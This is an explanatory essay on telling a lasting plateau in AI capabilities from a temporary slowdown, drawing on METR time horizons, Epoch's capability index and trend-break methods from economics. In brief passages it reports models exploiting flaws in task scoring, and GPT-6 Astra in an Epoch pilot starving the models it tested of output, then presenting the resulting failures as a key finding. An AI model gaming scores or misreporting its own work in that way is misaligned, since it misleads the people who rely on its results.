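# Telling a Lasting Plateau in AI Capabilities from a Temporary Slowdown

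## What a plateau is and why it is hard to recognise

A plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a long period in which the most capable systems improve much more slowly than they did before. A temporary slowdown looks the same while it lasts, but then the old pace returns. The difference matters to people who plan around the technology. For example, a legislature may be able to delay a law safely if progress stays slow for a decade, but may regret the delay if progress picks up again after a year.

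The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Developers build them in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers refine the model, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, reported that models improved in a mathematically regular way as pretraining grew larger, and they called these regularities scaling laws. AI companies then spent heavily in the hope that the laws would hold.

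### Two false alarms

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of each other that the next generation of models was running into trouble. OpenAI's unreleased model, code-named Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, according to the news summary *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. Yet the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google staff told reporters of similar disappointments with Gemini. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, said in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off.

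Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had warned since 2022 that AI would hit a wall, told TIME that "it seems like we are stuck". In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) of Georgetown Law concluded that explosive growth might be ending. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no wall. Most of the people best placed to know had a stake in the answer. Sutskever had just founded a company that had less computing power than its rivals and stood to gain if scale stopped mattering, while Altman's company stood to lose. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, trusted neither camp. They pointed out that a laboratory might hold back a larger model because the training run had failed for technical reasons, because the model was no better, or because engineers were still tuning it.

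The comparison with GPT-4 was also harsh. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, told TIME that GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times the computing power of GPT-3. Another increase of that size would have required up to a million specialised chips, more than any known cluster had at the time.

The reports about Orion were accurate. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and two former employees told Fortune that the company had intended it to be GPT-5. The mistake was to generalise from one stage of training to AI as a whole. By April 2025 OpenAI had o3, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o3 with the older GPT-4o. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and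 GPT-4o had 127.

Later figures show that the alarm was partly justified, because pretraining was improving slowly in late 2024, at least compared with what came later. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, fitted a line with one bend to that record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The record starts in 2022, so we cannot tell from it whether pretraining had slowed down or had been slow all along.

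The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted the next round of concern about a plateau. OpenAI had let expectations build for more than two years, and users found the model better at programming and sometimes worse at other things. In a New Yorker article, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport noted that more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. He likened GPT-5's gains to a software update and considered a future of steady but gradual advances. In the Financial Times, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues also took the model as a sign of slowing progress (*Is AI hitting a wall?*, 2025). Marcus pointed to a prediction market on which company would have the best model at the end of the month, where OpenAI's chances fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The drop is weak evidence of a plateau, because traders would also have sold OpenAI if they expected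 a rival to pull ahead.

Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from how people encountered it. A router passed each question to a stronger or weaker version of the model. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), observed that users sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. On one independent ranking, GPT-5 came top at its highest setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. OpenAI had also released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 was compared with a much more recent predecessor than GPT-4 had been. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, judged the gain between April 2024 and April 2025 alone to be larger than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

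METR's measurements showed no sign of a stall. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR's staff wrote in a 2025 progress report that capabilities might recently have been advancing faster than the long-term trend. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt pushed back his forecasts because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible, but he did not infer a stall.

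The following year's evidence counted against a plateau. In 2026, Fox put the longest measured horizon at 12 hours in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, and in May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In August, an unreleased Anthropic model made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture that certain special points of a function all lie on a single line. The model proved that more than 66% of them do, up from about 42% in the best earlier proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) recount this result in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* and conclude that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. This rule applies to both alarms.

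Marcus's 2025 complaint to Newport, that he heard few companies describe the newer models as much more useful whatever the benchmarks showed, has held up better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon kept growing from June to October 2026, but more slowly than the extrapolations imply, which is a reason to keep tracking real work separately.

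The claim of a plateau has not gone away either. In November, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report* that the scholars behind Stanford's hundred-year study of AI see scaling hitting its limits. That same month, Cotra and colleagues described pretraining as speeding up.

### How slow, and for how long

A usable definition of a plateau must say how slow progress has to be and for how long, which people who announce one rarely do. Here, a plateau means that progress at the frontier (the most capable systems in existence, released or not) is under a quarter of its earlier rate for five years or more. A temporary slowdown is a shorter fall in the rate, followed by recovery. Three slow years with no recovery yet can't be classified as either. Both cut-offs are conventions, and someone making a different decision could reasonably move them.

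A much shorter threshold would lead to false alarms. GPT-4 arrived 33 months after GPT-3, so anyone who counted only OpenAI's main releases and used a two-year limit would have declared a plateau just before one of the largest advances in the field. OpenAI's slow stretch in pretraining ended after about four years.

But five years is a long time for decisions about AI. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, horizons would double about 14 times in five years, growing by a factor of about 16,000. Even at a quarter of that pace, they would grow by a factor of about 11. In August 2025, Greenblatt was weighing the chance that AI would take over AI research completely before 2028, less than two and a half years away. Waiting five years to confirm a plateau would be too late for the decisions that depend on it, so any useful judgement has to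 be a forecast.

### Level, rate and the S-curve

The definition of a plateau concerns how fast capability grows, not its level. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months for three years. After that, it doubles every two years, a quarter of the earlier pace.

| End of year | Horizon (hours) | Hours gained in the year | Doublings in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
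| 2 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 48 | 2 |
| 4 | about 91 | about 27 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 128 | about 37 | 0.5 |

The level never falls, so it is still true in year 5 that the model has never been better. It also gains three times as many hours that year as in year 2. On an ordinary chart, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the line still climbs steeply in the last two years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, steady doubling is a straight line, so the slowdown appears as a bend after year 3.

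Two successive measurements can suggest a slowdown and still be consistent with the earlier trend. In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, 25 minutes longer than that of GPT-5, which was released three and a half months earlier. Taken alone, those two estimates imply a doubling time of about 14 months, less than a third of the pace since 2023. METR still judged the newer model to be on trend. The trend predicted about 240 minutes, well within METR's range of 75 to 350 minutes for the model.

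Many technologies follow an S-curve: slow growth at first, then a steep climb, then a flattening towards a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = k × (1 − level ÷ ceiling),

where k is the rate at the very beginning. At 1% of the ceiling, growth runs at 99% of its original rate, and nothing in the data hints that a ceiling exists. At half the ceiling the rate has halved. It drops below a quarter, the mark of a plateau, only once the level has passed three quarters of the ceiling. The early part of the curve is so close to a pure exponential that small changes in the data can, as METR notes, move the estimated ceiling wildly.

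Progress in a field can also follow several S-curves in succession. When one method flattens, researchers may find another that is still in its steep phase, and overall capabilities keep rising. This is a fair description of 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning replaced larger pretraining runs as the main source of gains. So even a clear flattening in one method is weak evidence about whether frontier capabilities have plateaued.

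### Six causes that look alike

A slowdown at the frontier of AI could have at least six different causes. At first, these can produce similar news, such as a late model, a modest improvement, or a disappointed staff member talking to a reporter.

| Cause | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| A physical or logical limit | Unrelated methods stall at the same level, ideally one that theory predicted, however much input they receive |
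| An exhausted method | More input to the old method buys little, while a different method gains from the same input |
| A shortage of some input | The price of that input rises, and developers who can get more of it keep advancing |
| A loss of funding | Spending falls on everything at once, and chips and staff become cheaper |
| Deliberate restraint | Developers could go faster and choose not to, holding back finished models or keeping computing power out of frontier training |
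| A measure that has stopped registering gains | A harder test separates models that the old test scores alike |

The hardest distinction to draw is between a limit and an exhausted method, because nobody can try every method. Narayanan and colleagues set a sensible standard for scaling, which is that it has not been shown to be over until many new ideas for continuing it have been tried and have failed. Some supposed limits are easier to dismiss. If human experts still do a task better than any model, the higher level of performance is evidently physically possible. This argument doesn't apply to the growing number of tasks on which models already exceed human performance. Pretraining loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable, but that does not cap what a model can do after further training.

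Shortages and funding losses both force researchers to run fewer experiments, even if they learn as much from each one as before. In 2024 Hu and Tong reported that developers had used up the easily accessible data and that power shortages were hindering training runs. Buyers respond to such shortages by bidding prices up. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) described how funding could be lost if profits fail to appear and investors withdraw. Buyers then disappear and prices fall.

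Restraint by developers has only recently become a realistic possibility. Pachocki presented OpenAI's loss figures as groundwork for an agreement among developers to pace their work. Such an agreement could easily mislead an outside observer. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a cap on pretraining would give developers a reason to push reinforcement learning harder and time to find better training methods. The pretraining curve would flatten while developers' ability to advance kept growing. Leicht adds that computing power keeps getting cheaper during any stall, so progress afterwards can be explosive.

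Measurement failures are common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Solaiman and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half saturated, meaning so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another.

A diagnosis should take the checks in this order, since an error in an early one spoils those that follow.

1. Check the measure. It needs room at the top, and it has to cover the best systems in existence, including any that developers are withholding. Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 goes no further than this, because many users were judging a weaker version.
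2. Test whether the rate has changed by more than noise and the gaps between releases would produce.
3. Compare progress with research input, meaning the people, computing power and money that go into it. Either the input has fallen or each unit of it buys less.
4. If the input has fallen, find out whether scarcity, lost funding or a deliberate choice reduced it.
5. If each unit buys less, look for another method that does better with the same input. The alarm of 2024 ends here, with reinforcement learning. A limit becomes the likely answer only after several unrelated methods have stalled at the same level.
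6. Find out how long stalls with the same cause have lasted in other technologies, and use that record to estimate the chance that this one will last five years.

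## Choosing a measure of capability that could reveal a plateau

Scores on a test can level off long before models stop improving. If one model answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly and its successor answers 95%, the score rises by only five points, even though the successor makes half as many mistakes. When a test is saturated, meaning that scores are close to the maximum, the flat line on a chart looks the same as a plateau in capabilities.

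The table shows six imaginary models, each better than the one before by the same amount, on an easy test and a hard one.

| Model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99% | 73% |

The gains shrink from 23 points to 1 on the easy test but grow from 3 points to 23 on the hard test. Someone who had only the easy test would wrongly conclude that capabilities had plateaued, and someone who had only the hard test would wrongly conclude that progress was accelerating.

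Scores near the top are also less reliable. If the answer key is wrong on 4% of questions, a perfect model scores about 96%. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone gives a score of 95% a margin of error of about three points either way, which is more than the difference between models 5 and 6.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Few benchmarks stay useful for the five years that it takes to confirm a plateau. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one formula:

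expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In item response theory, psychologists use the same logistic formula for the chance that a person of a given ability passes a test item of a given difficulty. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks. The table above uses this formula with a slope of 1 and a hard test four units more difficult than the easy one.

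Nobody knows C, D or α in advance. Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The search works because some models took more than one benchmark. Model 4 in the table, for example, scores 95% on one test and 27% on the other, which is enough to show that the tests are about four units apart in difficulty. Once that gap is known, a model that has taken only the hard test can be compared with one that has taken only the easy test.

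The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, and Epoch's published index reports the same measure in larger numbers. On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. A plateau would therefore mean a rise of less than about 0.14 units a year for five years.

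The index is weak in places where a plateau would show. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. A stall in one field can also be hard to see in a single overall score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it overall but three points ahead on software engineering.

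*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch changed the way it fits the index in November 2026. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, uses the benchmark scores to narrow those ranges, and tracks how the remaining errors depend on one another. This gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and, more relevant here, allows direct comparisons between models. If Epoch misjudges the difficulty of a benchmark that two models were both tested on, the error shifts both models' estimates in the same direction, so Epoch may know that one model is better than the other even when it is unsure of both scores.

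Saturation remains a problem for the revised index. On a logistic curve, only an infinitely capable model scores exactly 100%, so anyone fitting the curve has to treat a perfect score as something slightly lower. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on which lower score is used. With a slope of 1, treating 100% as 99% places a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while treating it as 99.9% places the model 6.9 units above.

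The latest readings do not suggest a plateau. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

### Difficulty in hours of human work

The practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, so METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced time horizons, which express difficulty in human working time.

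METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times their successful attempts at each task. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates instead. The AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and staff check for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against task length, and the model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours, because the curve uses a logarithmic scale, on which four is halfway between one and 16.

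A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with that horizon may still fail at some four-hour tasks. Among tasks close to its horizon in length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. An employee who knows the work might need less time.

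Horizon estimates become imprecise when a model passes nearly every task, because few failures remain to show where its success rate falls. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every 131 days, so a year-long stall could have gone unnoticed.

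Errors in the human completion times affect METR's estimates of time horizons more than its estimate of how fast they grow. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for these errors. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and the measured growth slower than the true growth.

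METR addressed the shortage of long tasks on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, compared with a best horizon of about an hour in March 2025. The new estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months, down from METR's earlier estimate of 4.3 months. The old set had too few long tasks to measure this faster progress clearly.

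### Work that a program cannot mark

METR's headline trend covers tasks that a computer can score. Developers can train models on such tasks directly, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt and a program can run code or check a sum in seconds. The value of a research direction, by contrast, may take months to become clear. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on other work might not have. Progress on open-ended work could therefore level off while the best-known measures keep rising.

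METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show how well models performed at one point in time, not whether they were improving. A test cannot show progress if every model fails it or every model passes it. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

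Epoch tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marks the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have sent every task back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

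In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a second round on 17 November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points over its predecessor, while OpenAI's gained nothing. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that progress on open-ended work has stalled across the industry.

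Before publishing the first round of the test, Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is sensible for finding what remains to be automated. But if testers keep removing the tasks that models pass, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay flat for years while AI takes over more of the work.

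Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with companies' internal data suggests a larger gap. Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons and estimates a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively.

One of the three objections from critics that Naam answers in an addendum is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting ECI scores to time horizons does magnify errors. In the version that Ho and colleagues published, the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the capability score, so an error of 0.1 in C changes the horizon by about 45%. But C would have to be off by about 0.95 to account for even the smaller of Naam's ratios for OpenAI, 33, which compares the internal horizon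 with an estimate for the same model. The frontier took 1.7 years to gain that much, so a fault in the index is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not published comparable figures. A large lead would help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the industry's frontier with two particular companies, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with one another.

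The last objection is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible as set. If 15% were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. This could explain much of the gap in level. But a constant share of impossible tasks lowers the horizon by the same factor every month, so it doesn't change the horizon's growth rate.

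The slower growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon matters most for detecting a plateau, but it is based on only four months of data. METR's trend predicts little more than one doubling in that time, and a modest change in the mix of tasks that staff give the models could hide a doubling. The gap in level is less surprising, since METR had found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

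### Whether the units mean anything

Defining a plateau as progress at less than a quarter of the earlier rate assumes that a unit of progress means the same thing before and after the slowdown. No existing scale guarantees this. Test scores can usually rank two models correctly, but they don't show how far apart the models are.

The distances between models on the ECI depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve of the same basic shape. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and stretch some parts of the scale. The distances between time horizons depend on whether we measure them in hours or doublings. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, was larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it was only about 1.3 doublings.

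Doublings of the time horizon, the usual choice, are not equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

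This could produce a false plateau. In the conversion by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and OpenAI's later o1 had one of about 46 minutes, so the frontier crossed most of the easy stretch between those two models. Ordinary progress afterwards will look like a slowdown to anyone who treats the pace of that period as normal.

A plateau can still be detected without natural units of capability, although their absence limits what the data can show. A complete stop would appear on any scale that ranks models correctly and still has room at the top, because no new model would rank higher. Only a severe distortion of the scale could make steady progress look like a fall to a quarter of the earlier rate. If several independent measures showed that large a slowdown together, a common distortion would be an unlikely explanation. The ECI and time horizons are only partly independent,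 because people design both kinds of test around what current models can nearly do.

Some thresholds have practical meaning, such as the point at which an employer hands over a task without checking every result. Hong and colleagues reached that point, at least in part, for basic charts. A count of such handovers moves in jumps and lags behind capability, but interpreting it doesn't require assuming a particular curve.

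### Models that the public cannot test

All these measures can miss the frontier if developers withhold their best models. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones.

Release dates alone don't show why releases have slowed. In August 2026, there were almost no new releases at the frontier. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and that OpenAI was pausing some development while it worked on possible misalignment. The White House was also planning to vet frontier models before release. Siegler also mentioned the less flattering possibilities that the companies wanted to cut spending before going public or had run out of computing capacity.

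METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included scores for unreleased Anthropic models, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's large Mythos models, and had otherwise kept its old pace. With the internal models included, Mowshowitz put the pace at about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

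dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress. dprkay preferred to read the chart as showing a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Both readings point to faster progress at Anthropic and are inconsistent with a plateau there.

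Withholding is much better at imitating a temporary slowdown than a lasting one. If developers always release models six months late, the public sees progress at full speed, only later. Public progress slows only while the delay is growing:

public rate = internal rate × (1 − months of delay added per month)

Developers would have to add more than nine months of delay every year to hold the public rate below a quarter of the internal rate. After five years, public models would be almost four years behind internal ones. That could happen if companies stopped selling their best models, but it would be easy to notice. A few months of extra delay is enough to produce a summer without releases.

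### Rules for choosing a set of measures

No single measure is enough. A reasonable minimum is a broad index such as the ECI, time horizons on tasks long enough that the best models fail, a sample of real work graded by hand, and internal figures from at least one leading developer. The following rules make such a set more likely to reveal a plateau and less likely to show one that isn't there.

- **Use tests on which the best models score between about 20% and 80%.** On a logistic curve, a small gain in ability moves a score of 50% about five times as far as a score of 95%, and about 25 times as far as a score of 99%.
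- **Introduce a harder test before the old one is full, and run the same models on both.** When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it did not retest the models from before 2023. It had to splice old estimates onto new ones to check the long-run trend, which came out at the same 196 days per doubling.
- **Fix the scale and the baseline period before looking at new results.** Otherwise an analyst can find a slowdown in hours, doublings or index points, whichever happens to show one.
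- **Report checkable and open-ended work separately.** Mark open-ended work by degrees, so that failed attempts can still show improvement, and keep counting the tasks that models have already passed.
- **Date each model by when its developer first had it working.** Where developers will not disclose this, a few flat months in the public record are weak evidence about the frontier.
- **Look for the same slowdown in measures that share neither tests nor markers.** If only one measure flattens, investigate that measure first.

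## Testing whether the trend has changed

In early 1970, the US president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that productivity, or output per hour of work, was growing at a trend rate of 2.8% a year. The trend rate is the underlying growth rate once short-term noise has cancelled out. Economists now agree that it fell sharply in 1973. The Council lowered its estimate to 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977, but did not reach 1.5%, which is close to the figure economists now accept, until 1979.

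A trend break is a lasting change in the trend rate, and the detection lag is the time from the break until the data can show it. In this case the lag was about six years. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, report a widespread belief that the lag led policymakers to overestimate how fast the economy could grow and set interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

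The Council was slow because productivity growth is very noisy. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, who collected the Council's estimates, found that the standard deviation of yearly growth is about as large as the whole shift of the early 1970s. One bad year therefore looks much like the first year of a slowdown. Even with figures from 1948 to 2003, a standard test for a single break in nonfarm productivity gave a p-value of about 10%, which many statisticians would not count as evidence of a break at all. (The acceleration of the 1990s, which partly undid the earlier slowdown, may have made a single break harder to find.)

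### Learning from surprises

Edge and colleagues found that one simple rule reproduces how economists changed their minds, both in the 1970s and in the 1990s:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the surprise, and the gain is the fraction of it that forecasters attribute to a change in the trend. Edge and colleagues use a gain of 0.115 a year. If forecasters expect 2.8% growth and get 1.5%, the surprise is −1.3 points and the estimate drops by only 0.15 points, to 2.65%. If growth then stays at 1.5%, the estimate closes another 11.5% of the remaining gap each year. After n years, it has moved a fraction 1 − (1 − gain)^n of the way to the new growth rate.

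| Gain per year | Absorbed after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 15% | 34% | 57% |
| 0.115 | 22% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.22 | 39% | 71% | 92% |

The middle row matches the Council's estimate well. After five years at 1.5%, the rule would have lowered an estimate of 2.8% to 2.2%. The Council's estimate in early 1978 was 2.1%.

A higher gain would have found the slowdown sooner, but at a price. With a gain of 0.22, one freak year that is three points above trend raises the estimate by 0.66 points, compared with 0.35 points at a gain of 0.115. The best compromise depends on how much the trend moves compared with the noise. The rule is a simple case of the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy observations, and the filter gives the best gain as

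gain = (φ ÷ 2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4 ÷ φ)),

where φ is the variance of yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise. A gain of 0.115 corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, which means that the trend typically moves about an eighth as much in a year as the noise does. Nobody knows φ precisely. Edge and colleagues cite one study whose 90% confidence interval for the gain includes zero, the value at which forecasters would never learn anything.

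Estimates of a trend can keep changing for years. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated one measure of underlying productivity growth for 2010 at 1.2%, then revised it to 3.0% in 2021. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) finds that such revisions are due more to growth in later years than to corrections to the old data.

### Choosing between two speeds

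The Kalman filter assumes that the trend drifts a little every year. But a plateau could arrive suddenly, and a different kind of model suits that case better. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, assume that the economy is always in one of two regimes, with fast or slow trend growth, and has some chance of switching between them each quarter. The model estimates the two growth rates (2.9% and 1.3% in the 2006 version) and the probability of being in each regime at each date.

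It also uses pay per hour and consumption per hour of work, which growth theory implies should follow the same long-run trend as output per hour. Kahn and Rich therefore split the growth of each series into a shared trend, a shared business cycle and noise of its own. They found that they could not establish a change of regime from the productivity figures alone, even after allowing for the business cycle.

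A simplified calculation shows why the extra series help. Suppose there is a 5% chance that trend growth has already fallen from 2.9% to 1.3%, and that annual noise has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the same size as the fall. A year of 1.3% growth is then about 1.65 times as likely if the trend has fallen as if it has not. It would take six such years to raise the chance of a fall to about 50%. If three series with independent noise all slowed by the same amount, each such year would multiply the odds of a fall by about 4.5, and two years would be enough.

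Kahn and Rich tested the model on the acceleration of the late 1990s, using only the figures economists had at the time. The probability of the fast regime rose clearly in the data for 1998 and was close to its final value by 1999, within two years of the switch. The Congressional Budget Office's trend estimate was still 1.8% in early 1999 and did not reach 2.7% until 2001. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because Kahn and Rich designed it after the acceleration, when they already had reason to think productivity moved between a fast and a slow regime.

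The model did worse on the next break. In mid-2005 it began to signal a return to slow growth, because pay was rising more slowly. Government statisticians then revised the pay figures upwards, and the signal faded. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and put the probability of the slow-growth regime below 5%. Later work by the economist John Fernald dates a slowdown in US productivity to the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis. If that is right, the model's signal was roughly on time, and Kahn and Rich were wrong to call it a false alarm.

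### What the tests find for AI

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves were a straight line, a line with one possible bend, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that grow steeper over time.

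A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a stiff one, so a close fit proves little. Epoch instead fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not say exactly how fast progress had become.

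WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained them. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real break in the trend.

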